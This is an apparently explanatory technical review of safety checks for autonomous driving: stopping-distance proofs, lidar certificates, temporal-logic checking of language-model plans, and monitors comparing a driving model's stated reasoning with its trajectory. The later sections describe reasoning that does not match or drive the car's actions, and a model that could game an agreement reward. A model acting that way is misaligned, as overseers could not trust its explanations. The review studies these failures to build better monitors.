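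Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 12.75 m before it responds, reaches 26 m/s and then needs 26²/8 = 84.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25²/16 ≈ 39.1 m, so the required gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58.2 m.

If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the formula gives it a stopping distance of 27²/16 ≈ 45.6 m, and the required gap falls to 51.7 m. The calculation is correct, but the gap is 6.5 m too short. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the front car at about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h. If engineers know that the speed error never exceeds 2 m/s, they can subtract 2 m/s from the reported speed before applying the formula. With an accurate reading of 25 m/s, this would increase the required gap to 64.2 m.

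Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the rule's other inputs in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They object that braking depends on the vehicle, the slope and the road surface, which can all change during the stop. Assuming the worst case everywhere makes the gaps impractically long. For example, a rear car that could brake at only 3 m/s² would need a gap of 86 m.

They also found that cars can collide partway through braking even when the gap satisfies the formula. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s and the rear car brakes at 9 m/s² from 30 m/s, with no delay. Both need 50 m to stop, so the formula requires no gap. But the rear car starts 10 m/s faster and slows by 5 m/s² more, so it gains 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m before their speeds match, and it hits the front car unless the gap is more than 10 m.

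Besides raising objections, Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover collisions during braking, and propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller ones, each with its own limits. A car could then keep a shorter gap on a dry, level road than on a wet descent. The proof would hold within each small domain only if the car recognised which one it was in. The RSS paper deals with perception errors separately, by combining sensing systems on the assumption that their failures are approximately independent. This answer is weaker than these remedies because the failures may not be independent.

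### A proof for a journey of any length

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a similar rule for unlimited time. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers two cars in a single straight lane. The controlled car's controller chooses an acceleration at least once every *T* seconds, while the other car may accelerate or brake freely within fixed limits.

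When the controlled car is behind, the proof uses the condition that it could brake now and stop in time, even if the car in front braked as hard as possible. Before each new acceleration, the checker tests whether the condition would still hold after another *T* seconds. If it would not, the car brakes. Prebet and colleagues proved that if the condition holds at the start of a control cycle, it holds at the end, and therefore for any number of cycles. For a car that keeps accelerating until the next cycle, their test requires exactly the RSS gap, which is again 58.2 m in the example.

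The proof also resolves some objections to RSS. It allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within their bounds during the journey. Prebet and colleagues also assume the front car can brake at least as hard as the controlled car's guaranteed minimum, which rules out the collision partway through braking.

The proof still relies on strict assumptions: no car cuts in from another lane, the cars start far enough apart to avoid a crash, and their positions and speeds are known exactly. When the controlled car is in front, its fallback is to speed up, which works because neither car can exceed the speed limit. Prebet and colleagues proved the cases with the controlled car in front and behind separately, each with only one other car. The proof does not cover a car between two others, which might have to brake for one and accelerate for the other.

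Prebet and colleagues tested the checker with a small neural network that chose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. The checker doesn't use the controller's internal workings, so it could check a language model's choice in the same way. In 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard, the network crashed 996 times on its own and never with the checker. Another version also avoided every crash. Instead of braking automatically, it took the network's most preferred safe action, much as Lin and colleagues work down a ranked list.

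The researchers also tried to prove a network safe without the checker. They trained a second network, with only two layers of 16 neurons, on more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but a verification program found 11,059 regions of inputs where the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations started in these regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked hard. In 40 cases, the car crashed even if it braked as the proof requires, but those crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps.

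The simulator was highway-env, which Lin, Wang and Doula and their colleagues also used. Prebet and colleagues found that its usual "brake" command only lowers a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by speeding up to 15 m/s. They had to train a new network with direct control of acceleration before their proof applied.

### Requiring evidence from the sensors

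None of these checkers can make up for a road user that perception misses. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes an MIT checker that requires sensor evidence that the road is clear.

They want a checker to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a checker with its own perception cannot do all three. Suppose it brakes whenever a certain share of lidar points come from nearby surfaces. A low threshold would make it brake for snowflakes, and a high one would make it miss a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow would solve this, but the software would be too complex to verify. They think RSS has the same weakness because it relies on the car's full perception system.

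They solve this by leaving the filtering to the main driving software, which sends the checker a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action and a selection of lidar points, each with a cryptographic signature from the sensor so that no other program can invent or alter it. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the light between the sensor and the surface that reflected it. The checker confirms that the points lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the lane without large gaps. If the main software mistakes a branch for snow and discards the points that hit it, the missing points leave a gap and the checker rejects the certificate.

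Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car. They used confetti as snow, and the checker accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. When they altered the main software to discard the points from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 82 lines of code and the software that prepared the certificates had 2,231, so the checker was far easier to verify.

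The evidence can't rule out objects small enough to fit between the points. One setting ruled out obstacles wider than 3.5 cm at a distance of 3.7 m, but only those wider than 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance, it could therefore rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. A thin horizontal object such as a car park barrier could also fall between two rows of points. The certificate shows that the lane is empty now, but not that a cyclist won't enter it. Chow and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates, but these rules use the speeds of other road users, so the checker would need evidence of those speeds too.

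Certificates for lane markings are weaker, because what a painted line means depends on convention. The checker tests whether the two proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with bright edges in the camera image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it failed when markings were faded or hidden by queueing cars. Each check took about 0.18 s, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a production car.

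They also assume that the main software can justify its actions, and they doubt that a single network connecting sensors directly to controls could do this. A separate program might be able to collect lidar points along a VLA's proposed trajectory, since the check needs the path but not the reasons for it. A car with only cameras could not provide this evidence, because a pixel, unlike a lidar point, does not show that the space in front of it is empty.

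## Checking plans against traffic rules written in logic

A path past a stopped school bus can be free of collisions and still be illegal. Whether it is legal depends on signals and on the order of events, which distance checks don't cover. Researchers therefore write traffic rules like this one in temporal logic and use a program to test a language model's plan against them.

### A school bus in temporal logic

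Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step, now or later", and X means "at the next step". The formula *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does, and that *q* does eventually hold. The rule that a car may not pass a school bus whose stop arm is out becomes

G (arm_out → ¬pass),

or "at every step, if the arm is out, the car is not passing". Here arm_out and pass are propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step.

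Software can turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between states as it reads the propositions. This one has two states, "legal" and "broken". It starts in "legal", moves to "broken" the first time arm_out and pass are both true, and stays there.

Suppose a language model proposes this plan for a car behind the bus:

- If a pedestrian is visible, stop.
- Otherwise, pass the bus.

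A model checker combines the plan with the automaton and with a model of the surroundings, in which the arm and the pedestrians can change at any step. It then explores every combination that can arise and finds this counterexample:

| Step | Stop arm | Pedestrian visible | Action | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | out | yes | stop | legal |
| 2 | out | no | pass | broken |

A child has climbed aboard and disappeared from view, but the arm is still out. If the plan also makes the car stop whenever the arm is out, none of the four combinations of arm and pedestrian leads to "broken". The plan then satisfies the formula for every sequence of observations, however long.

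A delay between observation and action changes the result. If each action depends on what the car observed one step earlier, the corrected plan fails too, because the arm can come out just as the car draws level with the bus. Only a car that never passes a bus could satisfy the formula. An engineer would probably blame the formula and replace it with

G ((arm_out ∧ ¬pass) → X ¬pass),

which forbids the car only from starting to pass while the arm is out. The corrected plan satisfies this version.

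People have written many such formulas by hand. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe sets for German motorways and for urban intersections. They note that encoding a whole traffic code is laborious, so researchers usually start with a subset of the rules.

### Feeding the results back to the language model

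A failed check can help a language model write a better plan. In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) use model checking to improve the prompt that produces the plans. GPT-4o receives a task such as "turn left at the intersection", writes the steps and converts them into an automaton in the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. NuSMV tests the automaton against rules in temporal logic. The loss used as feedback is the share of rules the plan violates, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2 and a "safety score" of 0.8.

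A language model then writes a critique of how the prompt led to the violations, and an optimiser model rewrites the prompt. Yang and colleagues repeated this ten times, with 20 sample plans each time. The procedure changes only the prompt, not the language model's parameters, so an engineer can read exactly what changed.

The group's earlier method, RLVF, ranks plans by the number of rules they satisfy and fine-tunes the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The table compares average safety scores on test tasks.

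| Method | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Rules pasted into the prompt | 0.013 |
| Hand-written examples in the prompt | 0.800 |
| LAD-VF | 0.860 |
| LAD-VF with hand-written examples | 0.950 |
| RLVF (fine-tuning) | 0.978 |

Fine-tuning gave the best score, but the gain did not transfer well. RLVF and LAD-VF both scored 0.90 on an outdoor robot, but RLVF scored lower on an indoor delivery robot (0.63 versus 0.88) and a robot arm (0.75 versus 0.85). Each figure comes from only 20 tasks.

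LAD-VF's improvement varies with the number of rules. With three rules, the test score rose from 0.317 to 0.860. With five, it rose from 0.350 to 0.668, and with ten, from 0.365 to 0.710. The abstract's claim of a rise from 60% to over 90% matches none of these results. Yang and colleagues also state that they used 15 rules, yet their main result of 0.860 is the same as the three-rule result.

### A better average is not a proof

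With three rules, a safety score of 0.86 means an average of 0.42 violations per plan. The share of fully compliant plans can range from 58%, if each faulty plan breaks one rule, to 86%, if each breaks all three.

The score also rewards caution. A plan that never moves the car would satisfy 13 of the 15 published rules, scoring 0.87, if the lights are not green at the start, as in one published example. The final prompt also favours stopping, since "Stop" is the only action its checks prescribe. It instructs the model to stop at a stop sign but doesn't specify when to set off again.

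Some of the improvement may also come from better syntax. One of the 15 rules requires only that the action be one of the four available, so any valid plan checked against all 15 would score at least 1/15, or 0.067. Pasting the rules into the prompt scored 0.013, which suggests that NuSMV could not read most of the resulting plans.

The model checker proves whether a plan satisfies the traffic rules, and the system rejects any plan that fails. Using feedback to improve the prompts or fine-tune the planner makes rejections less frequent, which saves time. But a car that skipped the check would be relying on the planner's average pass rate, which doesn't prove that the next plan satisfies the rules.

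A plan that passes is proved to follow the rules only within the model of its surroundings. Yang and colleagues print one plan that they report satisfies all 15 rules, one of which forbids moving forward unless the light is green. Read literally, the plan moves the car forward when there is an oncoming car but no stop sign or pedestrian, even if the light is not green. The printed listing omits how the surroundings change, and an assumption about those changes may exclude this situation. If so, the proof applies to a real road only if that assumption is true there.

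### A logic solver inside a neural planner

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen3, to write new rules for each scene. The perception system supplies a list of objects with their distances, speeds and times to collision. From this list, Qwen3 writes three to six suggestions, each with one of nine allowed actions, one of six allowed target speeds and a reason.

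Clingo, a logic solver, combines the suggestions with permanent safety rules. When they conflict, emergencies take priority over precautions, and precautions over legal compliance and efficiency. The solver returns one decision, such as "yield, zero speed". An engineer with the same facts and rules can trace how it reached that decision.

The software converts the decision into numbers that influence a neural planner and adjust the starting speed in a model of the car's motion. The network then adds its own correction to the path. The trajectory can therefore deviate from the decision, and no later step checks that the car yields.

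The solver's decision can be correct without any proof that the trajectory carries it out, as one of the paper's examples shows. The car was travelling at 6.9 m/s with a pedestrian 4.5 m ahead, and the solver correctly chose "yield, zero speed". The network lowered the starting speed by about 2 m/s, which a real car can't do instantly, and at first braked at about 2 m/s². If the braking stayed at that level, the car would need 4.9²/(2 × 2) ≈ 6 m to stop, which is further than the distance to the pedestrian.

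On the nuScenes recordings, the average collision rate fell from 0.09% for the baseline planner, MomAD, to 0.075%. The whole drop came from the three-second horizon, where the rate fell from 0.22% to 0.17%. The 150 validation scenes last about 20 seconds each at two frames a second, so that drop is about three frames in 6,000. Adding the motion model without the logic raised the average rate to 0.11%, so the logic may have helped, but the differences are too small to be sure.

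Wei and AbdAlmageed claim that their design "inherently guarantees collision avoidance", but its collision rate was above zero. They computed the rules in advance because the language model took about a second per frame. For use on the road, they propose running the language model less often and the solver, which takes under 5 milliseconds, on every frame. The car would then sometimes act on rules written for an earlier scene.

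### Human review of the formula

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) translates the rules once. A language model turns each English constraint into a formula, and an expert either approves it or asks for another attempt. The model then writes a complete plan, which software tests against the approved formulas. If the plan fails, the next prompt identifies the faulty step and the constraint it broke.

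In one example, a driver had to visit cities C and D before G. GPT-4o's first route went through C but not D, so the checker rejected it. After receiving the reason for the rejection, the model produced a longer route that passed.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 50 puzzles about stacking blocks and 50 about routes among 7 to 15 cities. It solved more puzzles than versions without feedback or without the ability to split a task into parts. Explaining the violation worked better than only reporting that the plan was invalid. None of the puzzles involved traffic, moving obstacles or sensor errors.

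Any plan the system returns is guaranteed to satisfy the approved formulas. The system may not find a plan, however, and it reports failure after a set number of attempts, so a car would need a safe fallback. The guarantee also depends on the expert's judgment that each formula means the same as the English, because nothing proves that it does.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The route example shows how easily the two can differ. The approved formula was

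G (¬*g* U (*c* ∧ *d*)),

where *c*, *d* and *g* mean that the driver has already reached cities C, D and G. Because "until" requires its second part to happen, the formula obliges the driver to visit C and D even on a trip that never goes to G. The English sentence does not. This made no difference in the example, where G was one of the destinations, but it would reject valid plans for other trips.

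A formula that is too weak is more dangerous. One of the LAD-VF rules is

G (pedestrian → F stop),

which Yang and colleagues describe as always stopping after observing a pedestrian. A car that drives through a crossing full of people and stops at the next junction satisfies it. Another rule forbids moving forward when a pedestrian is present, but none of the 15 forbids turning left into one. The rule about green lights is too strict in one respect, because it would never let a car go straight on at a junction without traffic lights. A model checker can verify a plan perfectly against any of these formulas.

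Language models often get the meaning wrong when they translate English into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark that tests such translation for descriptions of planning problems. GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2%. These rates may not carry over to traffic rules, which the benchmark did not test.

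Results for temporal logic are better. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model runs to translate the same English sentence, converts the resulting formulas into automata and computes sequences of events that some formulas allow and others forbid. Other language-model runs judge which sequences fit the English, and the translating runs revise their formulas. On four cleaned benchmarks, between 5.9% and 24.2% of the final formulas were wrong. After the researchers removed or rewrote ambiguous sentences in two of the benchmarks, the error rates on those two fell to 3.6% and zero.

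Real laws are much harder to translate. Sentences in one of these benchmarks average 9 words, while sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. Four runs produced translations with the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the Virginia sections.

Saha and colleagues had no correct formulas to compare against for these sections, so they used a partial test. For each formula, software produced one of the shortest sequences of events that broke it, and reviewers judged whether that sequence also broke the law. The formulas for 89 of 106 sections passed. The other 17 were either wrong or too doubtful for the reviewers to approve. A correct formula would pass this test, but so could an incorrect one that forbids the tested sequence and allows many other illegal ones.

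Conformal prediction can bound the remaining risk. ConformalNL2LTL, the translation method behind one of the benchmarks, guarantees that its translation of a new instruction is correct with at least a chosen probability, provided the instruction resembles the calibration examples. At 95%, a set of 100 translated rules could still contain five wrong ones on average, and the guarantee does not identify them. Calibration on nine-word instructions would also be weak evidence of accuracy on a 273-word statute. Calibrating on statutes would require many correct formulas, and Saha and colleagues had only six hand-written ones for Virginia.

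### The stop arm is also a perception output

Saha and colleagues found that the main weakness was missing propositions, even though their list had 352. Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and other behaviour, but the generated formula was "never drive aggressively". The formula summarises the law faithfully, but another program would have to determine what counts as aggressive.

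The school-bus formula has the same dependence, though it is less obvious. The proposition arm_out is true when perception reports that the arm is out, so the proof covers the report rather than the arm's actual position. If perception misses the arm, the verified plan passes the bus and still satisfies the formula.

Even rare misses matter when the car checks a bus's stop arm repeatedly. Suppose a bus stops for 30 seconds, perception processes ten frames a second, and each frame has an independent 0.1% chance of missing the arm. The chance of at least one miss in the 300 frames is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. If a single miss makes the car set off, it would pass about a quarter of stopped buses illegally. The risk would almost disappear if the car had to see the arm as folded for one second before setting off, but this would not help if glare or a parked lorry hid the arm throughout.

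A more cautious rule forbids passing unless perception has confirmed that the arm is folded:

G ((bus_stopped ∧ ¬arm_confirmed_in) → ¬pass).

Under this rule, the car waits when perception can't detect the stop arm, possibly for a long time behind an empty parked bus. The rule still relies on perception to recognise the vehicle as a school bus.

When a car passes a stopped school bus illegally, its logs can help identify the cause. If perception reported the bus's stop arm but no rule mentioned it, the cause was a missing rule. This could happen with the LAD-VF rules, which have no proposition for a school bus or a stop arm. If the rule produced a decision to stop but the trajectory continued, the fault is in planning, as it could be in Wei and AbdAlmageed's design. If perception never reported the arm, the logs would show that the car obeyed its formula at every step, and only the camera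 images or a witness could reveal the error.

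## Checking that the trajectory does what the model's reasoning says

In Wei and AbdAlmageed's design, the logic solver could output a decision to yield while the neural planner's trajectory continued without yielding. A VLA can fail the same way within a single model. It can generate text stating that the car will slow down for a red light, and its action expert may then produce a trajectory that doesn't slow down.

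Yu and colleagues propose using the written sentence as a specification. Engineers cannot write down the right manoeuvre for every scene in advance, but a VLA generates a description of one for each scene as it drives, and a runtime monitor can compare that description with the trajectory. This specification takes no extra work to produce, but its weakness is that it comes from the model under test.

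### True, matched and causal

Suppose a VLA writes "move left because a truck blocks the right side of the lane". Three things can be wrong with this sentence, and each needs a different test:

- There may be no truck. Someone has to compare the sentence with the scene.
- The trajectory may stay in the middle or go right. A program can compare the sentence with the trajectory.
- The trajectory may go left for reasons that have nothing to do with the sentence. Only an experiment can show this, for instance by changing the sentence and seeing whether the trajectory changes too.

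For monitoring, the model's stated reasoning must be true of the scene, but it doesn't have to cause the trajectory. If the reasoning correctly supports moving left and the trajectory goes right, a warning is useful whatever produced the trajectory. Whether the reasoning caused the trajectory matters more to a crash investigator who reads it as an explanation, or to an engineer who hopes to control the car through its text. A match between the reasoning and the trajectory does not show that either is right.

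### A third of the sentences were unusable

Yu and colleagues obtained their 150 pairs of explanation and trajectory by running Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that uses 3D scenes built from recordings of real drives. Each trajectory covers the next 6.4 seconds. They chose the pairs for variety, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving.

An explanation counted as reliable if the images supported everything it cited, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons fitted the manoeuvre. Annotators judged this without looking at the trajectory. Of the 50 explanations that failed, 43 cited something the images did not support, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, and six gave reasons that did not fit the manoeuvre. Six of the 50 failed on two of these criteria. In one case, the model wrote that it would keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed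 overtaking to the left, where a car was coming the other way.

The explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The specification is therefore weakest for lane changes and yielding, the manoeuvres that most need checking.

One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second labelled ten of them independently and agreed on nine. On a later set of hazardous scenes, the second annotator agreed on only 13 of 19, so the exact share of reliable explanations partly reflects one person's judgement.

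### How the lane-aware monitor works

In 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable explanation, the annotators found that the trajectory did not match the explanation. A mismatch could be a contradiction, an omission or a large deviation, such as when the model wrote "stop" but its trajectory only slowed the car.

This comparison is harder for software than for people because the explanation is in ordinary words and refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions. Yu and colleagues first tried fixed rules. A dictionary of 200 phrases turned the explanation into labels, thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature turned the trajectory into labels of the same kind, and the monitor raised an alarm if the labels differed. It caught nine of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms.

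Their next monitor gave another AI model, the judge, the explanation and the car's position, speed and acceleration at 0.8 s intervals. The judge scored the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. This caught more mismatches, but the judge often mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. But the lane curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading and appeared to contradict the explanation.

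The lane-aware monitor corrects for this. It takes the lane centrelines from a detailed map, picks the route that best fits the trajectory, and gives the judge each position's distance to the left or right of that route. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, missed five and raised four false alarms. F1, the measure that balances misses against false alarms, was therefore

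2 × 21 / (2 × 21 + 5 + 4) ≈ 0.82.

The fixed rules had an F1 of 0.38. The table compares four judges.

| Judge | F1, positions only | F1, lane-aware | Safe trajectories flagged by the lane-aware monitor (of 91) | Typical time per lane-aware check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 18 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 32 | 30.5 s |
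| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Every judge did better with the lane data, and the small Qwen model with that data beat Opus without it. Some errors remained because the judges were too literal. For instance, Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. Other errors remained because the judges' input didn't include the distance to the vehicle ahead, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether the car was keeping its distance.

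Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. Only Jev, which returns a probability for each score instead of writing text, came close to checking plans that fast. DeepSeek took 3.75 s, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 52 m. Yu and colleagues suggest that a monitor may not need to check every plan, because successive plans overlap, but they have not tested how often it needs to check.

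### Many alarms for each unsafe trajectory

Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). If matching and safety were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur in about one sample in a thousand. However, the same annotator assigned most of the matching and safety labels, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. Better judges cannot remove most of these alarms, because 19 of the safe trajectories did depart from their explanations without causing danger. Even with Opus, 18 of 25 alarms were for safe trajectories. A car that braked hard at each alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and could be hit from behind.

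Waiting for a second alarm in a row makes false alarms less common, but more mismatches go undetected. With Qwen as the judge, the share of alarms that were real mismatches rose from 58% to 88%, and the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

Monitors that ignored the explanation did worse. One raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe trajectories and flagged 33 safe ones. Yu and colleagues concede that this baseline was simple, because the simulator did not supply the data that stronger monitors need. They also tried 15 hand-picked unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, ten of which did not match their explanations. The lane-aware monitor flagged seven to ten of these, depending on the judge, and the version without lane data flagged seven to nine, so lane data no longer gave a clear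 advantage.

All of these results depend on someone first removing the unreliable explanations. Of the full 150 pairs, 17 had unsafe trajectories, and eight of those also had unreliable explanations. Yu and colleagues did not test the monitors on these pairs. On the road, nobody would sort the explanations, and a monitor could pass a dangerous trajectory because the trajectory matched a false explanation.

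### When a bend looks like a broken promise

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues found much less agreement for the same model in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, where they compared the side named in each model's text with the side where its trajectory ended.

| Model and dataset | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |
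| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |

For the two Alpamayo models, the text predicted the side about as well as chance. But Manalu and colleagues used the sideways position of the trajectory's endpoint and mention no correction for the shape of the road. This measure would count the nudge around the rubbish bin as a mismatch between the text and the trajectory.

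Even a gentle bend can cause this problem. A car that travels a distance *d* along a curve of radius *R* ends up about *d*²/(2*R*) to the side of its original heading. At 10 m/s, it covers 64 m in 6.4 s, so a curve with a radius of 500 m, which a driver would barely notice, moves the endpoint by 64²/1,000 ≈ 4.1 m. A nudge moves it by only a metre or two, so for nudges the measure mostly reflects which way the road bends.

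When the judges in Yu's experiment saw only raw positions, they flagged between 33 and 50 of the 100 pairs, although people found only 26 mismatches. Adding lane data removed false alarms on 21 different pairs. In 16 of those, the sideways movement measured from the lane differed by at least a metre from the sideways movement measured from the car's initial heading.

Road curvature may not explain the whole result. Left and right bends should roughly cancel across many scenes, so if the car moved a metre to the stated side and stayed there, the median endpoints for "left" and "right" should be about two metres apart. For Alpamayo 1.5, they differed by 0.01 m. Either many trajectories did not follow the text, or the car had passed the obstacle and returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory. A median over 155 scattered endpoints is also imprecise.

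AutoVLA's high score on the same dataset is weaker evidence that the measure works if AutoVLA mostly wrote about turns at junctions, which move the endpoint by many metres. On DriveLM, its median endpoints for left and right were 7.06 m apart. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction gives the direction, it could make the text and the trajectory agree without either influencing the other.

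The figure of 71 in 155 therefore probably understates how often Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories match its written reasoning. Measuring the same trajectories relative to their lanes would show by how much.

### Whether the text steers the car

To test whether the model's reasoning affects the trajectory, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, replaced the reasoning text and generated the trajectory again. Any change of wording can slightly affect a language model's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the remaining effect with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

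For Alpamayo 1.5, reversing the stated decision (for example, from "nudge right" to "nudge left") moved the trajectory an average of 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it did, which was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The figure was 18% for negating the decision and 14% for replacing it with one from another scene. For Alpamayo-R1, it was 15% for reversing the decision but about 3% or less for the other two edits. For ORION, another driving VLA, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. For ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the text had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

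Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, but the comparison with blank cameras may understate the coupling. A car with no images can go off course by many metres, whereas a reversed nudge should move the path by only two or three. The false text also contradicts what the cameras show, so a model that partly ignores an instruction to steer into a stopped truck is behaving well.

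In the same study, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed the trajectory by only 0.005 m more than a paraphrase did. False text can push the car off its path, but the model's own text seems to add little to what the images already determine. An investigator who read the text after a crash could not assume that the car would have driven differently without it.

Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase objects that the model had cited as reasons, such as a stopped truck, and then ran the model again. The new text never cited the missing object, which suggests that the text depends on the images. But the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right for a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its trajectory stayed almost the same. They do not report how often this happened.

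According to Yu and colleagues, *VLADriveBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally affects its actions, while ORION's only accompanies them. Their findings overlap with Manalu's, although the two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu's edits also affected Alpamayo 1.5 most consistently, and ORION's decisions had little effect. The studies differ mainly in how large an effect they count as strong. To check whether the text matched the trajectory, VLADriveBench compared stated and actual changes of speed, which bends in the road do not distort, while Manalu compared direction.

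Other experiments on Alpamayo-R1 give mixed evidence on whether its reasoning steers the car. Yu and colleagues report that Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the model's sensor inputs and found that trajectories deviated 5.3 times as much when the reasoning changed as when it did not. The text may have steered the car, but a severe disturbance could also change the text and the trajectory separately. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) describe a finding by Feng, Zhang and colleagues that small changes to the image could alter the action enough to cause a collision while the text stayed the same. A monitor might catch such a case, because the text would no longer match the trajectory.

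### Which Alpamayo had reinforcement learning

Training could explain some of the difference between the two Alpamayo models, but the sources disagree about how NVIDIA trained them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for each scene, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Yu and colleagues and *Commit2Drive* both report that Alpamayo-R1 was trained this way, with a reward for agreement between reasoning and action. Manalu and colleagues instead report that Alpamayo-R1 was trained only on examples, and that Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning.

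Both accounts could be right if NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 describes the full training method, but the weights NVIDIA released, which Manalu's team ran, come from an earlier stage. In that case, the team's scores for Alpamayo-R1 are not evidence about the agreement reward. Their comparison is also not evidence of what that reward does for Alpamayo 1.5, because they do not specify which rewards that model's reinforcement learning used.

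Reinforcement learning does not necessarily improve a model's written reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Foutter, Cercola and colleagues in which people rated outputs from Alpamayo models. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

### Rewarding agreement in training

Training can reward a model for matching its trajectory to its reasoning only if software can detect the match, and the software's check may be crude. Yu and colleagues based their fixed-rule monitor on the published description of Alpamayo-R1's reward, though their version may differ from the original. The monitor caught only about a third of the mismatches. If the real reward is similar, training would push the model to satisfy the rules, which a trajectory can sometimes do without matching the reasoning.

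*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the check easier by restricting the text. The model chooses from four speed decisions, such as "decelerate", and ten steering decisions, such as "left lane change", and then writes five future positions, one second apart. Rules turn these positions back into a decision. For example, the trajectory counts as accelerating if its average acceleration is at least 0.43 m/s².

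The model can increase agreement by changing its trajectory to fit its decision, or by changing its decision to fit its trajectory, which would not improve the driving. DriveMA's training therefore applies the reward for agreement only to the part of the output that contains the trajectory. The decision has a separate reward for matching what a human driver did.

| Training | Decision and trajectory agree |
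|---|---|
| Examples only | 91.31% |
| Plus a reward for good trajectories | 88.50% |
| Plus rewards for good trajectories and agreement | 98.80% |
| Plus rewards for good trajectories, agreement and correct decisions | 98.79% |

Rewarding only the trajectory slightly reduced agreement between the model's reasoning and its trajectory, so better driving does not by itself produce better explanations. Adding a reward for agreement cut mismatches from 11.5% to 1.2%, and the overall driving score rose slightly, from 8.009 to 8.052 on a scale based on human ratings.

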